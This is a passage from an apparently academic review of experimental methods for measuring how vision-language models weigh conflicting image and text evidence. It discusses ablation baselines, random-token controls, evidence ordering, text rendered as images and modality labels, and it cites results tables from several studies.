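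A replacement may also come from the wrong modality. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) overwrites single image tokens, and blocks of nine, with the language model's padding vector. This removes a patch and puts a text-side vector among the image tokens. The study measures how much the whole distribution of output probabilities changes, which can detect a shift towards text or image evidence but doesn't show which.

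For images, experimenters can instead change the pixels and let the vision encoder produce valid tokens. The result still depends on how they remove visual evidence. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) gave models an "unknown" option. Gemma-3-12B chose it for 9 per cent of questions when three quarters of the picture was blacked out, 78 per cent when noise was mixed in at a strength of 0.75, and 0 per cent when there was no image. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-VL-32B were 5, 81 and 0 per cent.

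*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blurred, all-zero and random-noise images as baselines and found that blur disturbed the input distribution least. Blur is a good choice for questions about small print or the shape of an object, but it would be a poor one for the sky question, because a blurred blue sky is still blue.

### Unrelated text shifts the score

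Unrelated text is the obvious replacement for a caption because it keeps the prompt long and fluent. Li and colleagues use it, along with filler, as a control when they change the order of the evidence. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such text by itself in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2-VL yes/no questions about images, with a Wikipedia sentence of 13 to 30 words inserted after the question. They first discarded sentences whose content resembled that of the image.

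Their decision margin, m, is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Plotted over many questions, the margin with the added sentence was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it:

m_with ≈ a × m_without + b

For LLaVA on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05 when a phrase introduced the sentence as "possibly related to the image". The line accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Because the slope *a* is below 1, it shrinks every margin, and the negative *b* then shifts it towards "no". On this line, a "yes" turns into a "no" if its original margin was below 1.05/0.55 = 1.91. For example, a margin of 1.5 becomes 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.23.

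Unrelated text is therefore not a neutral baseline for a conflict prompt. In the invented figures for the sky example, the question and image alone scored +4.0, and adding the passage about a gray sky lowered the score to −1.1, so leaving the passage out has an effect of 5.1. If an unrelated passage lowered the +4.0 to 0.7 × 4.0 = 2.8, replacing the gray-sky passage with it would have an effect of 3.9. The two estimates differ by 1.2 because text of any kind weakens the image-supported answer, and the experimenter has to decide whether to count that as part of the passage's influence.

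Wang and colleagues also varied the inserted text. The table gives the share of LLaVA's POPE answers that changed.

| Inserted text | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| "Possibly related" phrase and sentence, after the question | 16.5 |
| The same phrase without a sentence | 13.5 |
| Neutral phrase and sentence, after the question | 14.5 |
| The neutral phrase without a sentence | 6.7 |
| "Possibly related" phrase and sentence, before the question | 3.7 |
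| A caption from a photograph collection, after the question | 20.7 |

The phrase introducing a caption caused most of the harm even when no caption followed. An experimenter who compared only the first condition with a prompt without added text would have blamed the Wikipedia sentence. The comparisons between rows are more informative than the absolute rates, which need some caution because the main results give a rate of only 2.3 per cent for what appears to be the same condition as the first row.

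Wang and colleagues suggest that competition for attention produces the straight line. If Z is the sum of the exponentiated raw attention scores of a group of tokens, the original tokens keep a share

λ = Z_original / (Z_original + Z_added)

The attention output becomes λ times the original output plus (1 − λ) times the output from the added text. If the margin responds roughly in proportion, the slope *a* equals λ. In the simplest version of this account, longer texts should take more attention and so lower the slope. But when Wang and colleagues compared lengths with the text placed before the question, the slope rose slightly, from 0.70 for short texts to 0.74 for long ones. Dilution by the number of tokens therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and they offer the account as a first approximation rather than a full causal one.

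### Tokens on an object against tokens elsewhere

Ablation across modalities predates the current models. *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021) tested five models based on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Each input was a photograph, divided into regions, and its caption. The models had to predict a hidden phrase, such as "girl", from the rest of the caption and either the full image, the image without the girl's region, or no visual information. In the reverse test, they predicted the category of a hidden region with or without the caption. The researchers used 14,433 pairs of phrases and regions, and replaced image regions with an average vector and caption words with BERT's mask token.

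Removing all visual information worsened the prediction of words by up to 25 per cent, while removing the whole caption worsened the prediction of objects by only 1 to 10 per cent. Frank and colleagues found a likely reason for the smaller effect. The object categories came from an automatic detector and were often wrong, so a correct caption did little to help predict them. The smaller effect could also mean that the models made little use of language when processing images. The size of an ablation effect depends on the prediction target as well as on the part removed.

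Removing the girl's region reduced performance much less than removing the whole image, partly because overlapping regions still showed some of her. The drop was larger when the researchers also removed regions with smaller overlaps. This comparison does not show how much removing an arbitrary region of the same size would have reduced performance.

Neo and colleagues used random tokens to answer that question for LLaVA 1.5. In the comparison described earlier, 72 per cent of descriptions lost the object, against 2 per cent with random tokens. The difference was similar for other kinds of question. When they asked whether the object was present, ablating the object and its surroundings made 51 per cent of the correct answers wrong, while ablating 40 random tokens changed none. For specific questions such as "What is on the bed?", the figures were 87 and 0 per cent. Even ablating 250 random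 tokens, 43 per cent of the image, removed the object from only 24 per cent of the descriptions.

The objects were small, averaging 12.6 tokens each. Forty random tokens out of 576 would include about one of an object's tokens, so the random control mostly tested the loss of background. The researchers therefore added a tougher comparison, overwriting the 40 tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most important for the answer. This removed the object from 49 per cent of the descriptions, much more than random ablation did but less than the 72 per cent for the object's own area, which strengthens the case that location matters.

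In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the comparison with 2,248 objects, a newer model and three random seeds. They asked the models to name the objects in a picture and to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. They replaced the ablated tokens with an average image vector.

| Model and task | No ablation (%) | Object tokens (%) | Random tokens (%) |
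|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | 58.1 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, locating | 35.3 | 5.9 | 35.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, naming | 83.3 | 33.2 | 83.0 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, locating | 72.6 | 11.3 | 70.5 |

The object and random ablations both covered 8 per cent of the image for LLaVA, while the random ablation was slightly larger for InternVL. About 37 of the 39 points that LLaVA lost in naming were specific to the object's location, once the loss from the random ablation is subtracted.

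Both studies first discarded examples in which the model still identified an object after the researchers masked it with noise or painted it out. This sensibly excludes guesses from context, since a model may infer a keyboard from a nearby monitor. The percentages therefore cover only objects the model could not infer this way, and would be lower for ordinary photographs.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shuffled the image tokens, changing their order but not their content. Shuffling all of them reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for locating objects from 35.3 to 1.9 per cent but raised its score for naming them from 58.1 to 62.4 per cent. Shuffling only the tokens inside the object left both scores almost unchanged. They conclude that the object's tokens act as a container that marks its extent, largely regardless of their order. This fits LLaVA better than InternVL, whose score for locating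 objects fell from 72.6 to 37.7 per cent when they shuffled the tokens inside the object.

### Why random loss can cost so little

A near-zero effect from the random control does not prove that the model ignores most of the image. Lan and colleagues deleted image tokens at random before asking POPE questions. Removing 75 per cent of them lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by only about 3 percentage points. With no image, all the models they tested fell to near chance, so the models did need some visual information. The vision encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so the remaining tokens may contain information from the deleted ones.

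Changing the pixels avoids that leak, but it changed the answers less than one might expect. When asked about an object that was present, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" 96 per cent of the time, and blacking out the object lowered this only to 90 per cent. For Molmo-7B, the rate fell from 94 to 67 per cent. When the object was replaced with an unrelated one, the models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The rest of the scene can still suggest the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" fell after these changes, even where the answer stayed the same.

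Question format probably explains much of the contrast with Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who found large losses from ablating a few tokens. Their models had to name the object, whereas POPE questions include the name and take a yes-or-no answer. A random control is comparable with a target ablation only if both use the same questions.

Random deletion can also separate the effect of how many tokens are removed from the effect of which ones are removed. *When Language Overrules* (2025) uses it to test whether models favour text because many redundant image tokens dilute attention to the image. It removes 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the image tokens, either at random or according to their estimated importance. Changes that occur with both methods come from having fewer tokens, and any difference between the methods comes from which tokens they keep.

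Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, found signs that the pattern of deletion matters too. They asked TinyLLaVA, a small open model, 64 POPE questions while keeping only half of the image tokens. With the full image, it had answered 50 correctly. Keeping the first half gave 49 correct answers and keeping the last half gave 46. Evenly spaced tokens gave 52, and three random selections gave 54, 52 and 49. These results are consistent with a contiguous gap doing more harm than scattered ones, but the differences are only a few questions.

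In their main comparison, which tested the role of content, they shuffled the image tokens for 192 POPE questions or replaced them with random vectors that matched the mean and spread of each feature. Shuffling lowered average accuracy only from 79.2 to 79.0 per cent. Nearly 5 per cent of individual answers changed, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The random vectors lowered accuracy to 54.2 per cent.

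They then tried more closely matched noise on 48 of the questions, mixing the real image vectors with one another in a way that preserved their mean and all the correlations between features. Accuracy fell from 87.5 to 47.9 per cent. Replacing the thought tokens with matched noise had barely changed the results in CoVT and Mirage's planning task, so this control separates content that a model uses from content that it does not.

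The low accuracy could mean either that the model lost its evidence or that it stopped working properly. About half of POPE's answers are "yes", so both would give roughly 50 per cent. On a conflict prompt, measuring the probability of each answer separately would help to distinguish these explanations, because losing only the image evidence should make the text-supported answer more likely.

### The same replacement for text and image

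Deleting a caption and blanking a picture are such different operations that their effects are hard to compare. Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, therefore apply one rule to both. They sort the vectors of each modality into 256 clusters and move each token towards the centre μ of its nearest cluster:

x′ = μ + α (x − μ)

Setting α = 0 replaces every token with the centre of its cluster, which keeps the token's general type but discards its details. This change happens inside the model, at layer 12 for text and layer 16 for images, so it is an ablation but not strictly an input intervention.

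Across seven models and six visual tasks, replacing all the text after the image lowered accuracy by 25.9 points, while replacing all the image tokens lowered it by 6.5. The text consisted of the question, the instructions and the answer options, and no model can do the task without them, so the gap does not show that the models favour text over images by a factor of four. Paruchuri and colleagues make the same point and describe the gap as relative dependence.

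The choice of layer accounts for much of the gap in at least one model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same treatment of the image caused a drop of 22 points at the output of the vision encoder but only 2 points by layer 16, while replacing the text caused a drop of 27. These figures come from partly different samples. The drop may be smaller by layer 16 because image content had already moved to the text positions, as it does in LLaVA models.

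The study also includes a control for the direction of a disturbance. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B once normally and once with its text vectors moved part of the way towards the cluster centres (α = 0.4). They then adjusted the normal run's logits away from those of the altered run:

adjusted = normal + (normal − altered)

This raised accuracy by 3.27 points on average. Moving the vectors the same distance in random directions raised it by 0.40 points, so the size of the change does not explain the remaining 2.87 points. This random control is stricter than plain noise because it fixes the size of the change for every token. But the comparison used a single seed, so how much the random effect varies is unknown.

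They also repeated the adjustment while altering only one span of the prompt. On a task of detecting manipulated or generated images, altering all the text after the image raised accuracy by 7.6 points. Altering the span before the image raised it by 12.1 points, although that span holds template and control tokens rather than the question. A large effect from altering a span therefore may not come from the evidence in it. Without a random control for each span, we also can't tell whether the particular template tokens mattered or whether any disturbance early in the prompt would have helped.

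### From use of the image to preference under conflict

Most of these experiments do not measure modality preference. Neo et al., Schaumlöffel et al., Lan et al. and Qiao et al. measured whether a model uses the image when no caption contradicts it. Frank et al. measured how much each modality helps to predict the other. The Token Replacement Test measures a model's use of its own intermediate vectors, and the cluster replacement measures how much a model depends on the question relative to the picture when the two do not disagree.

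Wang and colleagues come closer in one comparison, where the added text supported the correct answer, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The slope *a* was highest with supporting text and lowest with contradicting text, so contradiction weakened the original visual judgement most. This ordering did not fully hold in their more realistic tasks.

A model can use the image and still favour the text, because its preference is the net result of both sources. Suppose that, in the sky example, overwriting the sky's image tokens lowers the probability of "blue" from 0.2 to 0.05 and raises that of "gray" from 0.6 to 0.75. The score falls from −1.10 to ln(0.05/0.75) = −2.71, an effect of −1.61. The sky tokens then have as much influence as the word "gray", in the opposite direction, even though the model answers "gray" both before and after they are overwritten.

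Conflict prompts also need a separate random baseline for each modality. Ablating random parts of the passage will tend to weaken the text evidence and raise the score, while ablating random parts of the image will tend to lower it. Averaging the two together could give a value close to zero even if both effects were substantial.

Some studies combine ablation with activation patching on the same examples. Pan and colleagues ran their conflict prompts with both sources and with each source alone. They then copied activations from the single-source runs into the conflict run and measured the change in the log-odds score. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies conflicts between an image and prior knowledge in a similar way, using patching to test whether a component is sufficient and ablation to test whether it is necessary.

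*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the image with noise and copies in the text-position activations from a run with the real image. The model recovers the correct answer, so those positions held enough visual information to produce it. Adding random spans to this design would let researchers test, on one set of conflict prompts, whether a span is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and whether any other span of the same size would work as well.

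## Changing the order and presentation of the evidence

Reordering a prompt keeps all the evidence and changes only its position, so nothing has to be replaced. It can also distinguish a preference for text from a preference for whatever is next to the question, which a fixed order cannot do.

Swapping the order of the text and image changes how far each source is from the question and which source can take up content from the other. If the instructions move with one of the sources, the two orders also differ in where the instructions appear.

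### Swapping the sources while the instructions stay put

Li and colleagues designed their prompts to remove that third difference. Each prompt has an instruction I, an attachment P (an image or a speech recording), a text T and a question with two options, q. They compare

(I, P, T, q) with (I, T, P, q)

The model is told to answer from the attachment and that a description accompanies it, with no hint about whether the description is correct. Every prompt is run twice, with the option letters swapped the second time, so that a bias towards answering "A" cancels out.

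Their swap score, C, is the change in the log-odds score when the attachment moves to the later position:

C = score(I, T, P, q) − score(I, P, T, q)

Suppose the sky prompt scores −1.10 with the image first and −0.45 with the image last. C is then 0.65, so moving the image from first to last almost doubles the odds of "blue", although the model answers "gray" both times. The average of the two scores, about −0.78, estimates the preference without the effect of order.

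Li and colleagues tested three vision-language models on 240 photographs from each of two question-answering collections, GQA and VQAv2, and three audio models on 240 recordings from each of two spoken-command collections, Fluent Speech Commands (FSC) and SLURP. To make descriptions that conflicted with the photographs, they changed the relevant fact, such as the colour of a cup, and kept the rest of the scene the same where possible. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attachment.

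| Model and data | Attachment alone | Attachment first | Attachment last | Shift | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 91.5 | 28.3 | 45.0 | +16.7 | 0.65 |
| Idefics3-8B, GQA | 89.6 | 41.0 | 67.7 | +26.7 | 3.83 |
| Pixtral-12B, GQA | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 | +12.1 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQAv2 | 99.2 | 70.0 | 85.0 | +15.0 | 1.07 |
| Idefics3-8B, VQAv2 | 97.5 | 66.9 | 95.0 | +28.1 | 4.77 |
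| Pixtral-12B, VQAv2 | 97.1 | 61.7 | 75.8 | +14.2 | 1.87 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, FSC | 98.1 | 20.2 | 47.7 | +27.5 | 3.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, FSC | 99.4 | 42.7 | 53.8 | +11.0 | 0.42 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, FSC | 97.9 | 27.3 | 53.3 | +26.0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, SLURP | 89.2 | 6.0 | 31.3 | +25.2 | 2.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, SLURP | 91.0 | 19.4 | 29.2 | +9.8 | 0.66 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, SLURP | 88.3 | 15.0 | 29.2 | +14.2 | 1.74 |

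Moving the attachment to the later position shifted results towards it in all twelve combinations, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points, and every confidence interval for C excluded zero. The two measures rank the models differently. On GQA, Pixtral's swap score was twice Qwen2.5-VL's, but fewer of Pixtral's answers changed, probably because more of its scores started far from zero.

Since the instruction is to use the attachment, a low percentage here also means that the model often failed to follow the instruction. The experiment therefore measures how well a model follows a request to use one source when a text contradicts that source, which may differ from what the model does when left to choose.

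### What the checks leave open

Moving an image might change a model's answers even when nothing contradicts the image. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the swap with an unrelated description and subtracted that shift from the shift under conflict. For Qwen2-Audio on FSC, the shift was 27.5 points under conflict and 5.8 points with the unrelated description, a difference of 21.7 points. The difference was positive in all twelve combinations, ranging from 9.4 to 28.8 points.

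One weakness of the subtraction is that the models were already right 82 to 99 per cent of the time with unrelated text, so they had little room to improve. On VQAv2, Idefics3's accuracy under conflict rose from 66.9 to 95.0 per cent, an increase of 2.24 in log-odds. The same increase would have raised its accuracy with unrelated text from 96.5 to 99.6 per cent, but it stayed at 96.5. At least for this model, the limited room to improve hides some of the baseline effect but probably not most of it.

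With a matching description, order made almost no difference. The main exception was Idefics3 on GQA, which lost 6.3 points when the image came last. It answered 98.5 per cent of those questions correctly from the text alone and 89.6 per cent from the image alone, so a shift towards the image meant relying more on the source it read less well.

Li and colleagues next tested whether models favour whatever they read last. They removed the image and swapped the order of a correct description and a conflicting one. The effects ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points over six combinations, so some models favoured the earlier text and others strongly favoured the later one. A general preference for the last source would not produce the negative values. But if reordering two texts shifts a model by 55.6 points, its shift between a text and an image may not need a cross-modal explanation. Li and colleagues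 accept that recency among texts may contribute.

Adding a sentence that told the vision models to prioritise the image in case of conflict did not remove the effect, and 89 to 145 per cent of the original shift remained. For Qwen2-Audio on FSC, the shift grew with the strength of the instruction, from 22.5 points with neutral wording to 27.5 with the main prompt and 34.6 with a stronger one. In a trial on 60 SLURP recordings, dropping the mention of a description barely changed the shift, which was 23.3 points instead of 21.7. The effect does not depend on multiple choice either, since free-form answers from Qwen2-Audio on FSC shifted by 33.3 points.

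They also inserted 64 or 256 uninformative tokens between the image and the text. This filler moves the earlier source further from the question and leaves the later one where it was. If being closer to the question gives a source its advantage, the filler should enlarge the order effect. It did in five of the six combinations, but the effect shrank for Qwen2.5-VL on GQA. Distance is a plausible part of the explanation for most of these models, although filler also takes up attention.

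### A result that reversed when the instructions stopped moving

Deng and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about order. They tested it in one model, Phi-3.5, and found that putting the text before the image increased the model's preference for text, whether the text was correct, wrong or irrelevant. They suggested that the modality of the first tokens may strongly influence which source the model favours.

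Li and colleagues noticed that this comparison had swapped the image with a whole block of text, which contained the task instructions and the warning about possible errors as well as the description. When they tested the same layout on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 VQAv2 questions, moving the image last again lowered the share of image-supported answers, from 42.6 to 28.9 per cent. With their own layout, on 807 questions that the model could answer from either source alone, moving the image last raised the share from 14.9 to 32.6 per cent.

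These two runs differ in more than the position of the instructions, because the second also drops the warning and offers two options. To isolate the effect of position, Li and colleagues kept the original instructions and warning but fixed both in front of the evidence. Moving the image last then raised the share of image-supported answers by 9.5 points, whereas it had lowered the share by 28.6 points on the same examples when the instructions moved with the text. The position of the instructions alone made a difference of 38.1 points.

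It is unclear how firmly this test establishes the size of the effect, because the text implies that it used the 807 questions, while the figure caption gives the sample size as 20. The larger runs support the change of direction whichever number is right. Nobody has shown that Phi-3.5, the model in the original experiment, also reverses.

The position of the warning to be careful with the text may be one reason for the reversal. When the image came first, the warning was after the image and closer to the question. Moving the image last put the warning further from the question, so the model may have paid it less attention. But the warning alone does not produce the reversal. On MCR-BENCH, a benchmark of conflicts between audio and text that reuses Deng and colleagues' approach, Li and colleagues kept the warning and still found that accuracy rose by 15 to 51 points when the audio came last.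 In vocal sound classification, it rose from 12.7 to 64.0 per cent. A study that tested only the audio-first order would have reported a strong preference for text.

### Before or after the question

Evidence in the later position has the advantage only when the question comes after both sources. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) compared prompts that put the image before the question with prompts that put the question and its options before the image, with no competing text in either. Across three models and three benchmarks, accuracy was 6 to 26 points higher with the image first. For example, InternVL2-8B fell from 61.6 to 35.5 per cent on MMStar, a set of questions chosen to require the image, when the question came first.

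Causal attention is a likely reason, because question tokens that come before the image cannot attend to it. In Li and colleagues' prompts, the question tokens could always attend to both sources.

*Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, 2026) tested four positions with seven models and six datasets. It kept the options in the same order and read each choice directly from the probabilities of the option letters at the end of the prompt. The distances in the table are averages for four of the models.

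| Position of the image | Text tokens between image and answer | Decisions that differ from the first row (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 45–51 | – | 70.8 |
| Between instruction and question | 43–46 | 4.2 | 70.9 |
| Between question and options | 31–33 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| After the options and answer cue | 4–6 | 41.0 | 52.2 |

Accuracy was lowest where the image was closest to the answer, so being near the end of the prompt does not in itself make an image more influential. Placing the image just before the question, which corresponds to Li and colleagues' later position, did not reduce accuracy. Both studies tested Idefics3-8B. Its share of image-supported answers rose by 27 to 28 percentage points when the image came after a conflicting text but before the question. However, its average accuracy fell from 64.4 to 26.8 per cent when the image came after the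 question and the options, with no conflicting text.

The losses in the last row look more like a breakdown than a change in how the models weigh the image. On a task with 26 pet breeds, the three models from outside the Qwen family averaged 4.3 per cent accuracy, which is about chance. Zhang also reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options. This changed 15.5 per cent of decisions with the image at the start of the prompt and 39.3 per cent with it at the end, where many choices therefore depended on the letter. For Idefics3, the figure was 82.4 per cent. LLaVA's standard template always puts the image first, so an image at the end is off-distribution for the LLaVA models.

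On a set of satellite images, moving a uniform grey picture of the same size from the start to the end of the prompt changed every decision made by Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-OneVision, but none made by Idefics3 and LLaVA-NeXT. Some changes therefore come from the position of the image tokens, regardless of what the picture shows.

### One passage among several

Text evidence is often a list of retrieved passages, and the order of those passages matters too. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models an image, a question and ten passages, one of which was known to contain the answer. They put that passage first, in the middle or last and kept the other nine in the same order. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, the models scored 16 to 26 points higher when the passage came first than when it came last. This is the opposite of the pattern for two sources,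 where being placed later helped a source.

Removing the image did not shrink the first passage's advantage in any of the three combinations tested. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one benchmark, the advantage grew from 16.5 to 22.6 points. Moving the image after the passages left it at 18.6 points. The advantage therefore does not depend on the first passage being next to the image, or on there being an image at all.

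The retriever's best match among the wrong passages normally came first, so relevance could have explained the model's preference for the first passage. To test this, Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the wrong passages. Among the errors in which Qwen2.5-VL copied an answer from a wrong passage, it copied from the least relevant one, now at the front, 73 times and from the most relevant one, now near the end, 7 times. When the first passage was already correct, a second correct passage at the end raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. One correct passage at the front led to higher accuracy (50.8 per cent) than two placed in the middle and at the end (41.7 per cent).

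In conflict prompts, a score can therefore depend on which sentence or passage contains the text evidence, even if the image stays in the same position. A random-token control spread evenly over ten passages would also mix positions the model uses heavily with positions it uses little.

### The same passage as text and as a picture

Photographs and descriptions differ in content as well as form. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed the difference in content by rendering passages as images of black text on a white background. Three models transcribed the images almost perfectly, so poor legibility is unlikely to explain the results with the standard rendering.

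They also controlled for prior knowledge. Each of their 13 models answered every question five times without evidence, and they kept only the questions on which all five answers agreed. For the main test, they chose questions that the model answered correctly from memory and added two passages, one as text and one as an image, that supported two different wrong answers. A model that ignored both passages would therefore give a third answer, the correct one. They then swapped the formats of the two passages and averaged the results, which cancels any difference in how persuasive the passages are.

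Lee and colleagues counted a source as followed only if three generated replies all matched its answer. Their gap, G, is

G = 100 × (image share − text share) / (image share + text share)

The score runs from −100, where the model follows only the text, to +100, where it follows only the image. InternVL3-8B scored −93 on the ConflictQA dataset when the image came first, following the text in about 90 per cent of cases and the image in about 3 per cent. When the image came last, it scored +59, following the text in about 18 per cent of cases and the image in about 70 per cent.

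Changing the order of the evidence changed the sign of G for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 of the 13 on NQ-SWAP. The NQ-SWAP count may be one too low, because the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B give a positive G but a negative difference between the same two shares. Counting sign changes is also a coarse measure, because OmniVinci's change from +0.9 to −0.8 on NQ-SWAP counts as much as InternVL3-8B's change of 152 points.

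The reversals have a common direction, although Lee and colleagues call the preferred modality "essentially arbitrary". Moving the image last raised G in 11 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and in 8 on NQ-SWAP. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for photographs and recordings, and extends it to pictures that contain only words.

The effects were larger on ConflictQA, where the competing passages were written separately, than on NQ-SWAP, which replaces one name in an existing passage. In NQ-SWAP, 97.9 per cent of the pairs become identical once the answers are masked. Lee and colleagues suspect that models rely more on form and position when the passages differ more. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

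An instruction to consider both sources jointly did not reliably balance them. With the image first, it moved G from −69 to −18 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but from an almost perfectly balanced +2 to +71 for GPT-5.4.

### Changing how the image reaches the model

Lee and colleagues also changed the images themselves, based on a difference between two model families. LLaVA-1.6 receives an image as square tiles, 336 pixels wide, plus a reduced view of the whole, while Qwen2.5-VL receives one resized image. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the tiled version without changing its weights. They then measured how much more often it followed a passage shown as an image than one given as text, when the passage contradicted its prior knowledge. On NQ-SWAP, this difference went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9.

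Lee and colleagues conclude that preprocessing is enough to reproduce LLaVA's leaning in a different model. However, the two models match on one number, from a test with a single source in the prompt. Tiling can also cut through lines of print, and the reduced view is cropped at the edges. Qwen2.5-VL would also follow the tiled passages less if they were harder to read, but the paper reports transcription results only for the standard rendering.

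The reverse exchange, in which LLaVA's images were first resized by Qwen's rule, moved LLaVA only from −34.9 to −30.9. This was a weaker intervention because LLaVA's own software still cut the resized image into tiles. It therefore leaves open whether LLaVA would lean towards text if it received images exactly as Qwen2.5-VL does.

Highlighting changes the prominence of the evidence without changing its words. Red letters or a yellow background across the whole image shifted G only slightly. The same colours on just the words that contained the answer shifted it much more, in both orders. Lee and colleagues treat highlighting the answer as a diagnostic, because anyone who does it must already know the answer. They argue that images can vary in a way that text cannot, but capital letters or asterisks could also mark an answer in plain text, and they report no such comparison. Colouring the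 whole image does serve as a control, like a random control in an ablation, and shows that the effect depends on where the colour is.

### Whether a preference remains when order cancels out

Lee and colleagues conclude that modality preference is better understood as an artefact of the evaluation setup than as a fixed property of a model. Their results support this for some models and contradict it for others. Averaging G over the two orders gives a model's overall leaning, and half the difference between them gives the effect of order. In the table, a positive leaning means that the model favours the image overall, and a positive order effect means that it favours the image more when the image comes last.

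| Model | ConflictQA: leaning | ConflictQA: order effect | NQ-SWAP: leaning | NQ-SWAP: order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +82 | +3 | +12 | +8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +33 | +31 | +6 | +1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +21 | +59 | −22 | +33 |
| InternVL3-38B | +32 | +53 | +1 | +41 |
| InternVL3-8B | −17 | +76 | −13 | +34 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −84 | −2 | −37 | −6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −95 | 0 | −77 | +2 |

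For Qwen3-Omni and the InternVL models, the order of the evidence has a larger effect than any preference for text or image, so a study with one fixed order would mostly have measured the effect of position. The two LLaVA models favour the text on both datasets and in both orders. Reversing the order changed the preference of LLaVA-1.6-7B in at most 0.15 per cent of individual pairs, compared with 67 per cent for InternVL3-8B on ConflictQA. LLaVA models also favoured text in experiments with photographs and with coloured shapes, so their preference is not limited to rendered passages.

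Li and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. Averaged over both orders, Idefics3 gave the most image-supported answers, followed by Qwen2.5-VL and then Pixtral, on both GQA (54, 37 and 30 per cent) and VQAv2 (81, 78 and 69 per cent). The three audio models also ranked the same on both speech collections. If rankings were random, the image and audio rankings would both repeat only once in 36 times. If the attachment had always come first, Idefics3 and Qwen2.5-VL would have ranked in a different order on GQA than on VQAv2.

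The word "artefact" also fits some of the causes better than others. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the order of the sources. But image preprocessing comes with the model, so a leaning it causes is still a property of the system people use, even if it lies outside the language model's weights.

The data matter at least as much as the model in several of these comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's leaning falls from +82 to +12 between the two datasets, and Qwen3-Omni's changes sign. An average over orders also may not match what a user would see in any one order. On ConflictQA, InternVL3-8B strongly favours the text in one order and the image in the other, which averages to −17, an apparently mild preference for text.

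## Removing and swapping the labels for image and text

Moving an image within the prompt also moves its label. In Gemma 3, the image tags move with the image tokens, and in many prompts the word "Caption:" moves with the caption. Reordering therefore can't show whether a model recognises a source by its label or by its content. To separate the two, experimenters leave the evidence in place and change only the label tokens, which are very few, often one tag on each side of several hundred image tokens. If this changes which source the model reports, some of the influence that other experiments attribute to the evidence may come from its labels.

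Hua, Yun and Pavlick tested this on 11 vision-language models in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*.

### Asking for one source by name

Each prompt pairs a photograph with a caption written for a different photograph. To ensure that the two scenes were unrelated, Hua and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model and required a cosine similarity below 0.2 between this caption and the photograph's own. Human evaluators checked 20 pairs and found none in which the caption fitted the photograph. The question then names one source, for example "What is in the image?" or "What does the caption say?". Half of the prompt variants put the image first and half put the caption first.

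This task has a correct answer, unlike a prompt that lets the model choose between the sources. The model must connect the word "image" or "caption" in the question with the right part of the prompt. It can fail because it favours the other source or because it cannot identify which part the word refers to.

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each answer came from the image, the caption or neither. Answers from either source count as valid, and selectivity is

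S = (answers from the requested source − answers from the other source) / valid answers

Suppose 72 of 100 answers come from the requested source, 18 from the other and 10 from neither. Selectivity is then (72 − 18)/90 = 0.6, which means 80 per cent of the valid answers used the requested source. A value of 0 means an even split, and −1 means every valid answer used the other source.

Selectivity needs to be read separately for image questions and caption questions. A model that always describes the image scores +1 on image questions and −1 on caption questions, and the average of 0 could be mistaken for confusion rather than a strong preference. Selectivity also leaves out answers that match neither source, so Hua and colleagues also report the share of valid answers. Their judge somewhat overcounted these. It agreed with human evaluators on 88 of 100 answers, but of the 13 answers that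 the humans assigned to neither source, it assigned nine to the image and two to the caption. These errors slightly raise selectivity on image questions and lower it on caption questions.

### What labels and content each predict

Hua and colleagues compared prompts in which the labels were intact, replaced with arbitrary ones, removed, or swapped between the image and the caption. If models relied on only one kind of cue, and used it perfectly, selectivity would be as follows.

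| Markers | Model uses only labels | Model uses only content |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 | +1 |
| Arbitrary | 0 | +1 |
| Removed | 0 | +1 |
| Swapped | −1 | +1 |

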